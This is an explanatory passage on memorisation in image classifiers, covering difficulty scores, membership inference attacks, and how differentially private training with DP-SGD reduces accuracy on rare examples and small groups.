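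Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and recorded every image's loss after each one. They then picked two groups of 100 images whose loss was still high at epoch 11. In one group, the loss later fell almost to zero, and in the other it stayed fairly high. They counted an image as vulnerable if the attack identified it as training data at a threshold that wrongly flags one outside image in a thousand. Of the outliers that the network fitted easily, 29% were vulnerable, compared with 12% of those that it fitted poorly and a baseline of 5%. (Over the whole training set, the attack identified 9.7%, so the poorly fitted outliers were only slightly more exposed than images in general.)

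These numbers show that equating difficulty with memorisation can be misleading. Both groups were hard early in training, but the network had stored much more about the outliers it eventually fitted. Final loss is no better a guide, because both easy and memorised images can have a loss near zero.

Pollock and colleagues therefore proposed scoring each image by the 75th percentile of its losses over all epochs minus the 25th. The score is large when the loss stays high for a good part of training and then drops. Of the 250 images with the highest scores, 92% were vulnerable to the attack, as were 76% of the top 5%. By comparison, 21% of the 250 images picked by final loss were vulnerable. Averaging the loss over training did about as well as the new score, which agrees with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that averages over the whole of training make the best substitutes. Recording the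 losses adds almost no training time. The score ranks images but gives no threshold for calling one vulnerable, and Pollock and colleagues did not test whether it separates rare images from wrong labels.

The table compares the main scores. The costs are for one data set and assume that a suitable network design already exists.

| Score | What it measures | Cost | Does it tell atypical from mislabelled? |
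| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial distance | Smallest pixel change that alters the answer | One network, plus a search for each image | No |
| Holdout retraining | How far the output moves after more training on other data | One network, trained further | Not tested |
| Ensemble agreement and confidence | Whether several networks agree and are sure | Several networks | No, though combining them with the boundary and privacy scores helps |
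| Smallest reliable ε | How strict private training can be before the answer goes wrong | Many private networks | No, but helps to find atypical groups in combination |
| C-score | Accuracy on the example without training on it | 500 to 600 networks | Slightly: wrong labels tend to rank lowest |
| Average probability of the label | How early the network learns the example | One network | Finds random wrong labels well, but rare examples also score low |
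| Second-split forgetting time | Whether other data overturn a learned label | One network, trained in two stages | Best of these, unless the network relies on a misleading cue |
| Prediction depth | The layer at which the answer settles | One network, or 250 for the four groups | Partly: some rare images fall in with unclear ones |
| Spread of the loss over training | Whether a network fits a hard example late | One network | Not tested |

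## Rare examples under differentially private training

If networks label the burning forest correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that don't, anyone who sees a network get it right has strong evidence that the picture was in the training data. Differential privacy limits how strong such evidence can be, so it also limits memorisation. The privacy budget ε sets the theoretical limit, but in practice DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, keeps memorisation well below it, and most of the resulting accuracy loss falls on rare examples.

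### The cap on memorising one example

Researchers usually state the guarantee with two numbers, ε and δ. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example, and any set *R* of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in R]+\delta$$

The factor e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ is a small allowance for failure, preferably less than one divided by the number of training examples. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) treats two training sets as differing in one example if one contains a picture that the other lacks. The memorisation score also compares training with and without a single example.

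A cap on the score follows directly. Let *p* be the probability that a network labels an example correctly after training with it, and *q* the probability after training without it. If *R* is the set of all models that get the example right, the definition gives *p* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>*q* + δ. If *R* is the set of all models that get it wrong, and the two training sets change places, it gives 1 − *q* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>(1 − *p*) + δ. Adding these inequalities and solving for *p* − *q*, which is the memorisation score, gives

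$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved the same cap for membership inference attacks. The cap applies to membership advantage, the probability that the attacker correctly recognises a training example minus the probability of a false alarm. An attacker who guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the network labels it correctly has an advantage equal to the memorisation score, so the two caps have to agree. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) calls this the tightest bound known, and attributes any remaining slack to the requirement that the guarantee cover every possible data set. Feldman used a simpler cap, e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + δ, which exceeds 1 once ε passes 0.69 and then no longer limits the score.

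The table gives the cap for δ = 0. The last column applies to an example like the burning forest, which networks label correctly 10% of the time without training on it.

| ε | Highest possible score for any example | Highest possible score when *q* is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The columns differ because only examples of middling difficulty can reach the general cap. At ε = 1, reaching it requires a network to be right 27% of the time without the example and 73% with it. A network that is right 10% of the time without the example can reach only 27% with it. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb that, for small ε, the score is at most about ε*q* + δ, where *q* is the probability of being right without the example. Strict privacy therefore restricts memorisation most for the examples a network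 is least likely to get right without training on them.

At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow the network's accuracy on the burning forest to rise from 10% to 99.97%. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, recommend reporting results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, which cover the range researchers usually consider. Over most of this range, the guarantee alone barely limits how far a network can memorise one example.

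### How many similar examples count as rare

Suppose that the training set contains *k* similar pictures of burning forests. Removing one of them changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so removing all of them, one after another, changes it by at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. This property is called group privacy. With δ = 0, the cap on the joint effect of the *k* pictures is

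$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{k\varepsilon}+1}$$

Here the joint effect is the probability that a network labels a burning forest correctly after training on all *k* pictures, minus the probability after training on none. At ε = 0.1, the cap is about 0.05 for one picture, 0.46 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. (If δ is above zero, the allowance for failure also grows with *k*, faster than in proportion.)

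What counts as rare therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. Ten similar pictures at ε = 0.1 are subject to the same cap as one picture at ε = 1. The cap stops mattering once *k* times ε reaches about 5, which takes one picture at ε = 5, fifty at ε = 0.1 and 500 at ε = 0.01. Fifty pictures of burning forests would hardly be a rare subpopulation for an ordinary network, and none would have a high memorisation score, because the network could learn the label from the other 49. At ε = 0.01, the algorithm has to treat all fifty much as an ordinary learner would treat an outlier.

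Differential privacy limits the effect of a single example but gives a much weaker guarantee for a cluster, so privacy weakens when training examples resemble one another. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide real data sets so that the training examples were alike and differed from the examples left out. Standard attacks could then identify the training examples perfectly, even after differentially private training. The researchers stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy. A training algorithm cannot hide the existence of a cluster and also learn from it how to label new members. In a more realistic test, all the training examples came from one health region and the others from elsewhere, so an attacker could exploit regional differences.

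### What the cap costs in accuracy

In Feldman's theorem, each singleton that a learner fails to fit adds τ<sub>1</sub> to its expected error. Feldman also worked out how many singletons a learner must get wrong when its memorisation is limited. Suppose that the rest of the data don't help predict a singleton's label, so that the best guess is right with probability *b*, and that no memorisation score may exceed γ. The learner then mislabels the singleton with probability at least 1 − *b* − γ. With ten equally likely labels and a cap of 0.5, it gets at least 40% of singletons wrong on average.

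Differential privacy gives a slightly different figure because the cap depends on *b*, the learner's probability of fitting the singleton without training on it. A private learner fits such a singleton with probability at most e<sup>ε</sup>*b* + δ. With ten labels and ε = 1 this is 27%, so it gets at least 73% of singletons wrong. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, this adds about 5.8 percentage points to the error, compared with about 7 for a learner that guesses on every singleton. At ε ≈ 1.8, where e<sup>ε</sup> is 6, it adds about 3.2 points, the same as under a cap of 0.5.

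The result holds even under a weak form of privacy, in which the algorithm protects only the labels and releases only its prediction on one input. Keeping the network secret and publishing only its answers would therefore not avoid the loss of accuracy.

Feldman notes that group privacy extends the result to subpopulations with a few examples. At ε = 0.1, if there are ten possible labels and the correct one is unpredictable, a learner fits a subpopulation of ten examples with probability at most 27%. Such a subpopulation typically makes up about ten in every 50,000 new inputs, so a learner loses far more accuracy by missing it than by missing a singleton. Feldman suggests that this may explain at least part of the gap between private and ordinary training. He also proposes a looser ε for small subgroups, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk to their privacy.

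At larger privacy budgets, the predicted loss of accuracy nearly vanishes. By the second inequality in the derivation of the cap, a private learner at ε = 3 must still get about 4.5% of the singletons wrong, which adds about 0.4 points to the error in the Zipf example. At ε = 8 the minimum falls to 0.03%. The guarantee alone would therefore make private networks at ε = 8 only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. In practice they are much less accurate because of how they are trained.

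### DP-SGD step by step

An ordinary network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm picks a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for them, which is the change to the network's weights that would increase the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Abadi and colleagues' private version, DP-SGD, goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each of the *N* training examples with probability *L*/*N*, so that the expected batch size is *L*.
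2. Compute a separate gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen bound *C*, shorten it to length *C* and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by *L*.
5. Move the weights a little in the direction opposite to the result.
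6. Keep a running account of the privacy that the steps have used up, and stop when it reaches the budget.

In symbols, the noisy gradient in step 4 is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2\mathbf{I})\right)$$

Clipping ensures that no example can move the sum by more than *C*, and the noise is large enough to hide a difference of that size. A small *C* distorts the average gradient, while a large one requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

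Much of their contribution was a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, they could guarantee ε = 1.26 after 100 passes through the data, while the best earlier method could guarantee only 9.34. The training was identical in both cases, so a smaller ε can come from better accounting, with no change in what the network memorises.

The privacy accounting must also cover the worst case, including an attacker who controls all the other training data. A lone example usually has far less effect than the privacy budget permits.

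### Why rare examples lose most

In ordinary training, a rare example can make up for its rarity with a large gradient, which stays large and keeps changing the weights until the network gets the example right. Clipping removes this advantage, since a gradient of length 170 then has no more effect than one of length 1. Common examples suffer less because hundreds of similar gradients add up, while the noise does not grow with their number.

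Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, studied the effect on MNIST. They cut the training images of the digit "8" from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. With a batch size of 256, a typical batch contained two or three eights and nearly 30 of each of the other digits. They set the clipping bound *C* to 1 and the noise multiplier to 0.8, and trained for 60 epochs, which gave ε = 6.23.

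With these settings, a single unusual image appears about once per epoch and can move the gradient sum by at most 1 each time, or 60 over the whole of training. The noise from some 12,800 steps builds up to a standard deviation of about 90 in the same direction. The image's contribution is therefore smaller than the noise, although the guarantee at ε = 6.23 would allow a memorisation score of 0.996. Ten similar images could together contribute 600. This rough calculation overestimates the contribution of rare images because it assumes that their gradients always point the same way, whereas in practice their directions change as the weights change.

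To separate the effects of clipping and noise, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained networks with only one of them.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Average gradient length for "8" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then fell quickly |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | Rose to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs |

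Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the digit "8" by four percentage points. With only noise, the gradients for "8" were large enough to outweigh it. With only clipping, the network learned slowly, but each step was still in the right direction. Using both reduced accuracy by 20 points, because clipping shrank the gradients for "8" to about the size of the noise. Accuracy on the digit "2" fell only from 99% to 98%.

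Training for longer did not close the accuracy gap for the digit "8". Its gradients were still large after 60 epochs, so the network had much left to learn, but further epochs used up the privacy budget. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε. When only 50 eights remained in the training set, the private network could not learn the digit with ε below 10.

At this privacy budget, the cap on the joint effect of a group of 500 images is practically 1, so the guarantee did not require the 20-point loss that DP-SGD caused.

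### Which small groups are affected

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses in more natural data. They trained networks to tell men from women on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. For age classification, they divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most on the groups where the ordinary network was already least accurate.

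One set of wildlife photographs has eight classes, ranging from 20,574 birds to 1,119 ray-finned fishes. On this set, a network trained with differential privacy at ε = 4.67 nearly matched an ordinary network on the large classes but did significantly worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, as both networks classified them well despite their relatively small number.

Their experiment on tweets is weaker evidence. The data contained 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and private training reduced accuracy much more on the smaller group. But the private network learned so slowly that the researchers marked 90% of the tweets with a special emoji that indicated both the right answer and the dialect. The result may therefore show mainly that private training is slow to learn a rare emoji.

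Group size alone does not predict how much accuracy a group loses under differentially private training. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy dropped by 68 percentage points on an underrepresented class and by 7 on the well-represented ones. On two census data sets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not always lose more. The paper lists several possible reasons, including the type of model and the complexity of each group's data. In terms of Feldman's theory, a small demographic group is not necessarily a rare subpopulation. If the features that predict income for men also predict it for women, a network can learn the pattern from the larger group and does not need to memorise examples from the smaller one.

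Groups with lower accuracy can also receive weaker privacy. The stated ε assumes that an example's gradient has the full length *C* at every step, but an easy example often has a shorter gradient and so reveals less. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. On a gender classification task with face photographs, it was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Membership inference attacks confirmed that these differences reflect real differences in risk.

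Some of the harm is specific to DP-SGD. PATE, another private method, trains many "teacher" networks on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a "student" network. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison in which PATE also reduced accuracy unevenly across groups, but by less than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. An intermediate number of teachers gave the smallest disparities. Each teacher trains without privacy and can memorise anything in its own part of the data. But if a subpopulation has one example, only one teacher trains on it and the others can outvote that teacher, so PATE cannot help with singletons either.

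### Accuracy with and without privacy

The first deep networks trained with differential privacy were clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. Abadi and colleagues reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10 they reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, against about 80% for the same procedure without privacy. As evidence for his theory, Feldman cited 2017 results of 98% with privacy and 99.2% without on MNIST, and 82.7% with and 92.8% without on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

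The gap was small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The long-tail theory predicts this pattern, since MNIST has little variety and Feldman and Zhang found few memorised images in it. The pattern could also arise simply because noise does more damage on harder tasks.

Abadi and colleagues also noticed that private networks were about as accurate on their training data as on test data. Since the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, these networks had memorised almost no labels, although a budget of ε = 8 would have permitted it. The small gap means that the networks did not overfit, but on the long-tail theory it is also a sign that they failed to learn from rare examples.

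Accuracy has improved since, mostly through changes to the training method. Mokhtari and colleagues credit De and colleagues with raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images from 50.8% to 79.7% by using larger batches, several altered copies of each image and running averages of the weights, among other changes. In Mokhtari and colleagues' own tests at ε = 3, a small network trained on fixed, hand-designed image features reached 69%.

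Mokhtari and colleagues also tested medical images, because photographs of cats and cars are rarely private. EyePACS contains 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded for damage from diabetes, and CheXpert contains over 224,000 chest X-rays. The team measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows their results without any public data.

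| Data set and network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyePACS, small network on fixed features | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS, large network (Wide ResNet) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| CheXpert, small network on fixed features | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CheXpert, large network (Wide ResNet) | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |

Private training at ε = 8 lowers the small network's performance by only one or two points. On CheXpert, however, the large network scored nearly seven points higher than the small one in ordinary training but no higher in private training. Comparing ordinary and private training on the small network alone therefore understates the loss from privacy, because without privacy nobody would choose the small network. The large network's advantage in ordinary training may come from memorising rare cases,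 which DP-SGD prevents, though these averages don't show which patients' X-rays account for it.

The changes that worked for CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on the medical images. Larger batches helped in most experiments on CheXpert but not on EyePACS, which is about a sixth the size. Pre-training on public images helps more. With it, the best published results on CheXpert are 89.2% at ε = 8 and 93.7% without privacy.

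### A theory of DP-SGD on a long tail

Feldman's theorem applies to any private algorithm, so it cannot explain losses specific to DP-SGD. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how clipping and noise affect a small network as it learns.

In this model of the data, each input consists of two patches in random order. One is the signal, a fixed pattern that all members of a class share, like the outline of a horse. The other is noise, a random pattern that differs from example to example and is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds. The two patches are at right angles, so neither gives any information about the other.

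The data noise has a different distribution in each class. It is ξ = **A**<sub>*y*</sub>ζ, where ζ is a vector of independent random numbers and **A**<sub>*y*</sub> is a matrix specific to class *y*. If the matrix for horses stretches some directions strongly and the matrix for cars stretches others, the noise patch alone can reveal the class. A network that has memorised noise patterns from the training examples can then classify an input whose signal is too weak to identify the class.

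The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. It contains the same number of filters for each class, and each filter's response depends on how well its weights align with a patch. Zhang and colleagues measure memorisation by how well a filter's weights align with the noise patch of a training example.

They define the long tail using an ordinary network, trained without privacy. An input belongs to the tail if its noise patch lines up with that network's weights at least *L* times as strongly as is typical. For example, if alignments follow a bell curve and *L* is 2, about 2% of a class is in the tail. Feldman's definition depends instead on how often a kind of example occurs. Their definition also favours ordinary networks, because it selects inputs that match what an ordinary network has memorised.

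Zhang and colleagues prove three theorems:

- **Memorisation.** The alignment with a training example's noise patch is at least as large as a sum that grows with every training step, minus a term for the privacy noise. Clipping multiplies each contribution to the sum by a factor equal to the clipping bound divided by the combined size of the signal and the data noise. If the bound is 1 and the combined size is 20, memorisation builds up at about a twentieth of the speed.
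- **Training loss.** The loss on a training example is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The other comes from the privacy noise and doesn't shrink, and it is larger for classes with fewer examples. If one class has a tenth as many examples as another and is otherwise the same, this term is at least ten times as large.
- **Test error.** If the signal is strong enough, the error over a whole class is small. If the signal is weak but the noise patterns of the classes differ enough, the error on the tail is still small, because the network can rely on memorised patterns. Privacy noise raises the threshold for both results, and it raises the error limits themselves.

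The comparison between the tail and the whole class comes from the third theorem. Suppose the bounds on the two errors are equal without privacy. The bound for the tail multiplies the privacy noise by about the square root of the number of dimensions, while the bound for the whole class multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the desired confidence level. With 1,000 dimensions and 95% confidence, these factors are about 32 and 2.7. If the signal and the data noise are of similar strength, the same privacy noise therefore weakens the bound for the tail much more.

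The theory also predicts how privacy affects learning from very unusual inputs. Without privacy, the limit on the tail error falls as *L* rises, because the network can make more use of a more distinctive noise pattern. Once the privacy noise is large enough, raising *L* no longer lowers the limit, and the network cannot use distinctive patterns. Longer training makes this worse, because the privacy noise has to grow with the square root of the number of training steps.

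These theorems give upper limits on error, and a higher limit does not prove a higher error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error is larger on the tail and that the training loss cannot become arbitrarily small, but strictly they have shown only that their guarantees are weaker. The two limits on test error also hold under different conditions, so for some data only one of them applies. The proofs further assume that the dimension is high relative to the number of training examples and that each batch contains a fixed share of the data. CIFAR-10 violates the first assumption, with 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images.

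### Testing the theory at ε = 8

Experiments can show whether the errors behave as the limits suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained all their private networks for 20 epochs at ε = 8 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, with a clipping bound of 1. In theory, this privacy budget hardly limits memorisation.

The first experiment used two-layer networks of 100 neurons and synthetic data from the paper's own data model, with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class. The strength of the signal and the difference between the classes' noise patterns varied across runs. Ordinary networks classified new inputs well even when the signal was almost absent, as long as the noise patterns differed enough. Private networks did nearly as well as ordinary ones when the signal was strong, but with a weak signal their accuracy dropped sharply, however distinctive the noise patterns were.

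They also followed one setting through training. In the ordinary network, the alignments with the signal and with the noise patches reached a similar size. In the private network, the alignment with the noise patches was much lower and became negative, so the network had learned mainly from the signal. This is direct evidence that DP-SGD suppresses memorisation more than learning of shared features, at least in data built to contain both. The small training set probably exaggerates the effect, because the noise DP-SGD must add for a given privacy budget grows as the data set shrinks.

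Real images do not come divided into signal and noise, so Zhang and colleagues needed a substitute for the tail in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They calculated how much each test image adds to the overall size of its class's covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary together, and treated the images that add the most as the tail. These images differ strongly from the average of their class.

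Ordinary networks were almost equally accurate on the images with the highest and lowest scores, but private networks were significantly less accurate on those with the highest. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that private training reduces accuracy on images that depend on memorised patterns.

The result fits their theory, but the substitute for rarity is weak. An image that contributes heavily to the covariance is far from its class average, but many training images may still resemble it. A digit drawn in unusually thick strokes might score highly even if hundreds of training digits look the same. The ordinary networks may have achieved even accuracy by memorising the rare patterns, or the images may have been easy enough to classify from common features, which private training then learned less well.

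Feldman and Zhang found pairs of memorised training images and similar test images in CIFAR-100, which would allow a closer test. If private training loses accuracy because it prevents memorisation, the drop should be concentrated on the 888 test images in those pairs, and it should be larger there than on other test images that are equally hard for networks trained without privacy.

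## Whether difficulty belongs to the data or to the training algorithm

Zhang, Xie and colleagues defined the long tail by which examples an ordinary network had memorised, then asked how private training affects those examples. This approach works only if examples that are difficult under one training method are also difficult under another. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that their five difficulty scores appeared to be "consistent properties of the training data, and not the model". They reported that the scores ranked examples in broadly the same order despite large changes in training settings and architecture.

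The five remaining scores agree partly because scores that behaved differently were discarded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One discarded score ranked examples by when a network learned them, and different architectures gave different orders. Another used the size of the loss gradient in an already trained network, and it varied a good deal from one such network to the next. Learning order is also hard to dismiss as a bad measure, since Jiang and colleagues found that learning speed was the best single-run substitute for the C-score.

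### What a score can depend on

The difficulty of an example can be written as a function of five things:

$$d = D(z;\; S,\, a,\, p,\, r)$$

Here *z* is the example with its label, *S* is the rest of the training data, *a* is the architecture, *p* is the procedure that turns gradients into weights (including any clipping and noise), and *r* is the random seed. In Feldman's memorisation score, *A* stands for both *a* and *p*, and the probabilities are averages over *r*.

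"Difficulty belongs to the data" can then mean that *d* hardly changes when *a*, *p* and *r* change, or, more weakly, that the values change but the order of the examples stays the same. The weaker claim is enough for many purposes, such as finding wrong labels. Under either reading, a photograph has no difficulty of its own, because the formula includes *S*.

### Other seeds and other architectures

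In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20, a small network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and scored every training image in each run. They used eight scores, including average loss, average accuracy and the number of times the network forgot an image, and added precomputed values for ensemble agreement and holdout retraining.

The rankings were noisy even after averaging over five runs. From one five-run average to another, the median image moved by 3 to 10% of the data set, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. Between 5 and 20% of the images switched between the easy half and the hard half. The scores of hard images generally varied more between runs, but the easy images had such similar scores that small changes reordered them too.

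Some of this variation reflects real differences in how hard an image is for each network, since an image's loss in a given run predicted its accuracy in that run better than its loss averaged over all 40 runs did. Averaging over enough runs still gives a stable score. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, scored CIFAR-10 images by how easily an attacker could tell that they were in the training data, and compared two separate sets of 100,000 networks. The scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same. Few people can train 100,000 networks, and Kwok and colleagues point out that five or ten runs are more usual for large models.

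Different scores agreed fairly well once averaged. The lowest rank correlations, which involved ensemble agreement, were still above 0.6. A single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation across the scores, and every score contributed to it almost equally. This is good evidence for one shared notion of difficulty, but Kwok and colleagues scored only training images, on the standard split, so their common factor describes how hard an image is to learn. The memorisation score also depends on how networks perform on an image left out of their training, and Kwok and colleagues suspect that this forms a second common factor. Baldock and colleagues' four groups of birds suggest the same.

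To test whether architecture affects difficulty scores, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design) of several widths and depths, with 20 runs of each variant, and compared each image's average score between pairs of designs. Many differences were statistically significant, and they were larger between a ResNet and a VGG than between a shallow and a deep ResNet. Kwok and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell whether a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16 had produced a set of scores, using only the eight images whose scores changed most significantly. For most types of score, the classifier was right every time on separate runs. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than guessing.

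A statistically significant difference in average difficulty can be small and need not change the ranking of images. If every image were slightly harder for a VGG, many tests would be significant but the ranking would stay the same. However, a uniform shift would also have affected the eight least sensitive images. The sensitive images were also visibly harder than the insensitive ones, so architecture seems to matter most at the hard end of the ranking, where the rare examples are. Feldman and Zhang's finding that four architectures memorise broadly the same images is compatible with this, since broad overlap still allows many exceptions.

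In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues found a more uniform pattern in language models. They trained models to tell which of two replies to a prompt had been preferred by people or another model. For each of 300 held-out examples, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably picked the preferred reply. The models learned the examples in much the same order across 40 runs, in which four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters were each trained separately on ten random portions of the data.

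This seems to contradict the footnote reporting that learning order changed with the architecture. The likely explanation is that the language models were all transformers pretrained on huge collections of text, whereas image networks trained from scratch have less in common.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the difficulty ranking carried over between models, but the point at which examples became too hard to be useful had to be found again for each one. They ranked about 7,000 preference examples by difficulty and trained models of three sizes on growing shares of them, easiest first. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with 64% of the data and the 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main reason that hard examples did harm.

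### Removing the neighbours

The effect of the other data is the easiest to demonstrate. *The Privacy Onion Effect* trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran a strong membership inference attack on every image. It then removed the 5,000 images most vulnerable to the attack, retrained on the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack.

At a threshold that wrongly flags one in 10,000 images from outside the training set, the attack originally identified 1.5% of training images. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that were later kept, so removing the others should have cut the share identified by a factor of 15. After retraining, the attack identified 0.6% of the 45,000. Some images that had been safe became identifiable once the more extreme ones were removed.

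Carlini and colleagues ruled out several dull explanations:

- The scores were too stable for chance to produce the effect.
- Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller data set was not to blame.
- Removing 5,275 near-duplicates first made no difference to the conclusion, and neither did peeling off 100 images at a time in 50 rounds.
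- The network might have had a limited capacity to memorise, which the removal freed for other images. To test this they filled the gap with 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 with random labels, which should have used up the capacity again. The remaining images stayed as exposed as before.

The last result suggests that each image's exposure to the attack depends on particular neighbours. The experiment used the ten images whose exposure rose most after all 5,000 outliers were removed, leaving out any with duplicates. Removing the outliers had raised the attacker's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each one produced more than half of that increase. For ten random images, the same step raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

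Under the long-tail theory, we should expect an example's memorisation score to depend on both the training set and the network. If a training set has only two pictures of burning forests and someone deletes one, the other becomes a singleton and its memorisation score rises, although the picture hasn't changed. The frequency of a kind of picture in the source is a property of the data, but the score depends on how many such pictures ended up in the training set and how well a given network can use them.

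A person whose example looked safe in a privacy test can become exposed when other people withdraw their data, so the test's result holds only for that exact data set. Deleting the images that networks memorise does not make a data set safe either. For example, removing the share of ImageNet that Feldman and Zhang found to be memorised would presumably have caused networks to memorise other images.

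### What private training could do to a ranking

Architecture, seed and neighbours all vary in ordinary practice. Differentially private training changes the procedure *p* much more drastically. It could do three things to a ranking of examples by difficulty:

1. Keep the order and raise the bar. Everything gets harder, and the network loses examples from the hard end of the list first.
2. Change the order, so that some examples that ordinary networks find easy fall below others that they find hard.
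3. Make the outcome for an example depend on the noise, so that a network gets it right in one run and wrong in the next.

The three can happen together, but they have different consequences. A hospital can use a ranking from ordinary networks to identify the patients a private model will fail if the order stays the same, but the ranking may miss them if the order changes.

Some evidence suggests that examples keep the same order of difficulty under private training. In the 2019 comparison, the privacy score, which is the smallest ε at which private networks reliably get an example right, correlated strongly with the four scores from ordinary networks. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives each example its own ε by tracking the length of its gradient during private training and adding up the privacy loss from each step. Harder examples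 tend to have a larger ε, which means weaker privacy protection.

On CIFAR-10, the individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with half the images above 6.7 and about 35% at the maximum. On MNIST, where most digits are easy, only about 3% reached the maximum, and half had an ε below 0.43. On every data set, the correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) similarly reports that many examples have stronger privacy than the stated guarantee, and that the ones a network classifies correctly have the strongest privacy.

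Pollock and colleagues found that final loss is a poor guide to exposure in ordinary training. But a network trained with differential privacy does not fit its hardest examples, so their losses stay high and still identify them. The individual ε cannot rank the very hardest examples, because every image whose gradient reaches the clipping bound at every step has the maximum ε. On CIFAR-10, a third of the images are tied at that maximum. These results show only that private training ranks examples consistently; they do not compare that ranking with one from ordinary training.

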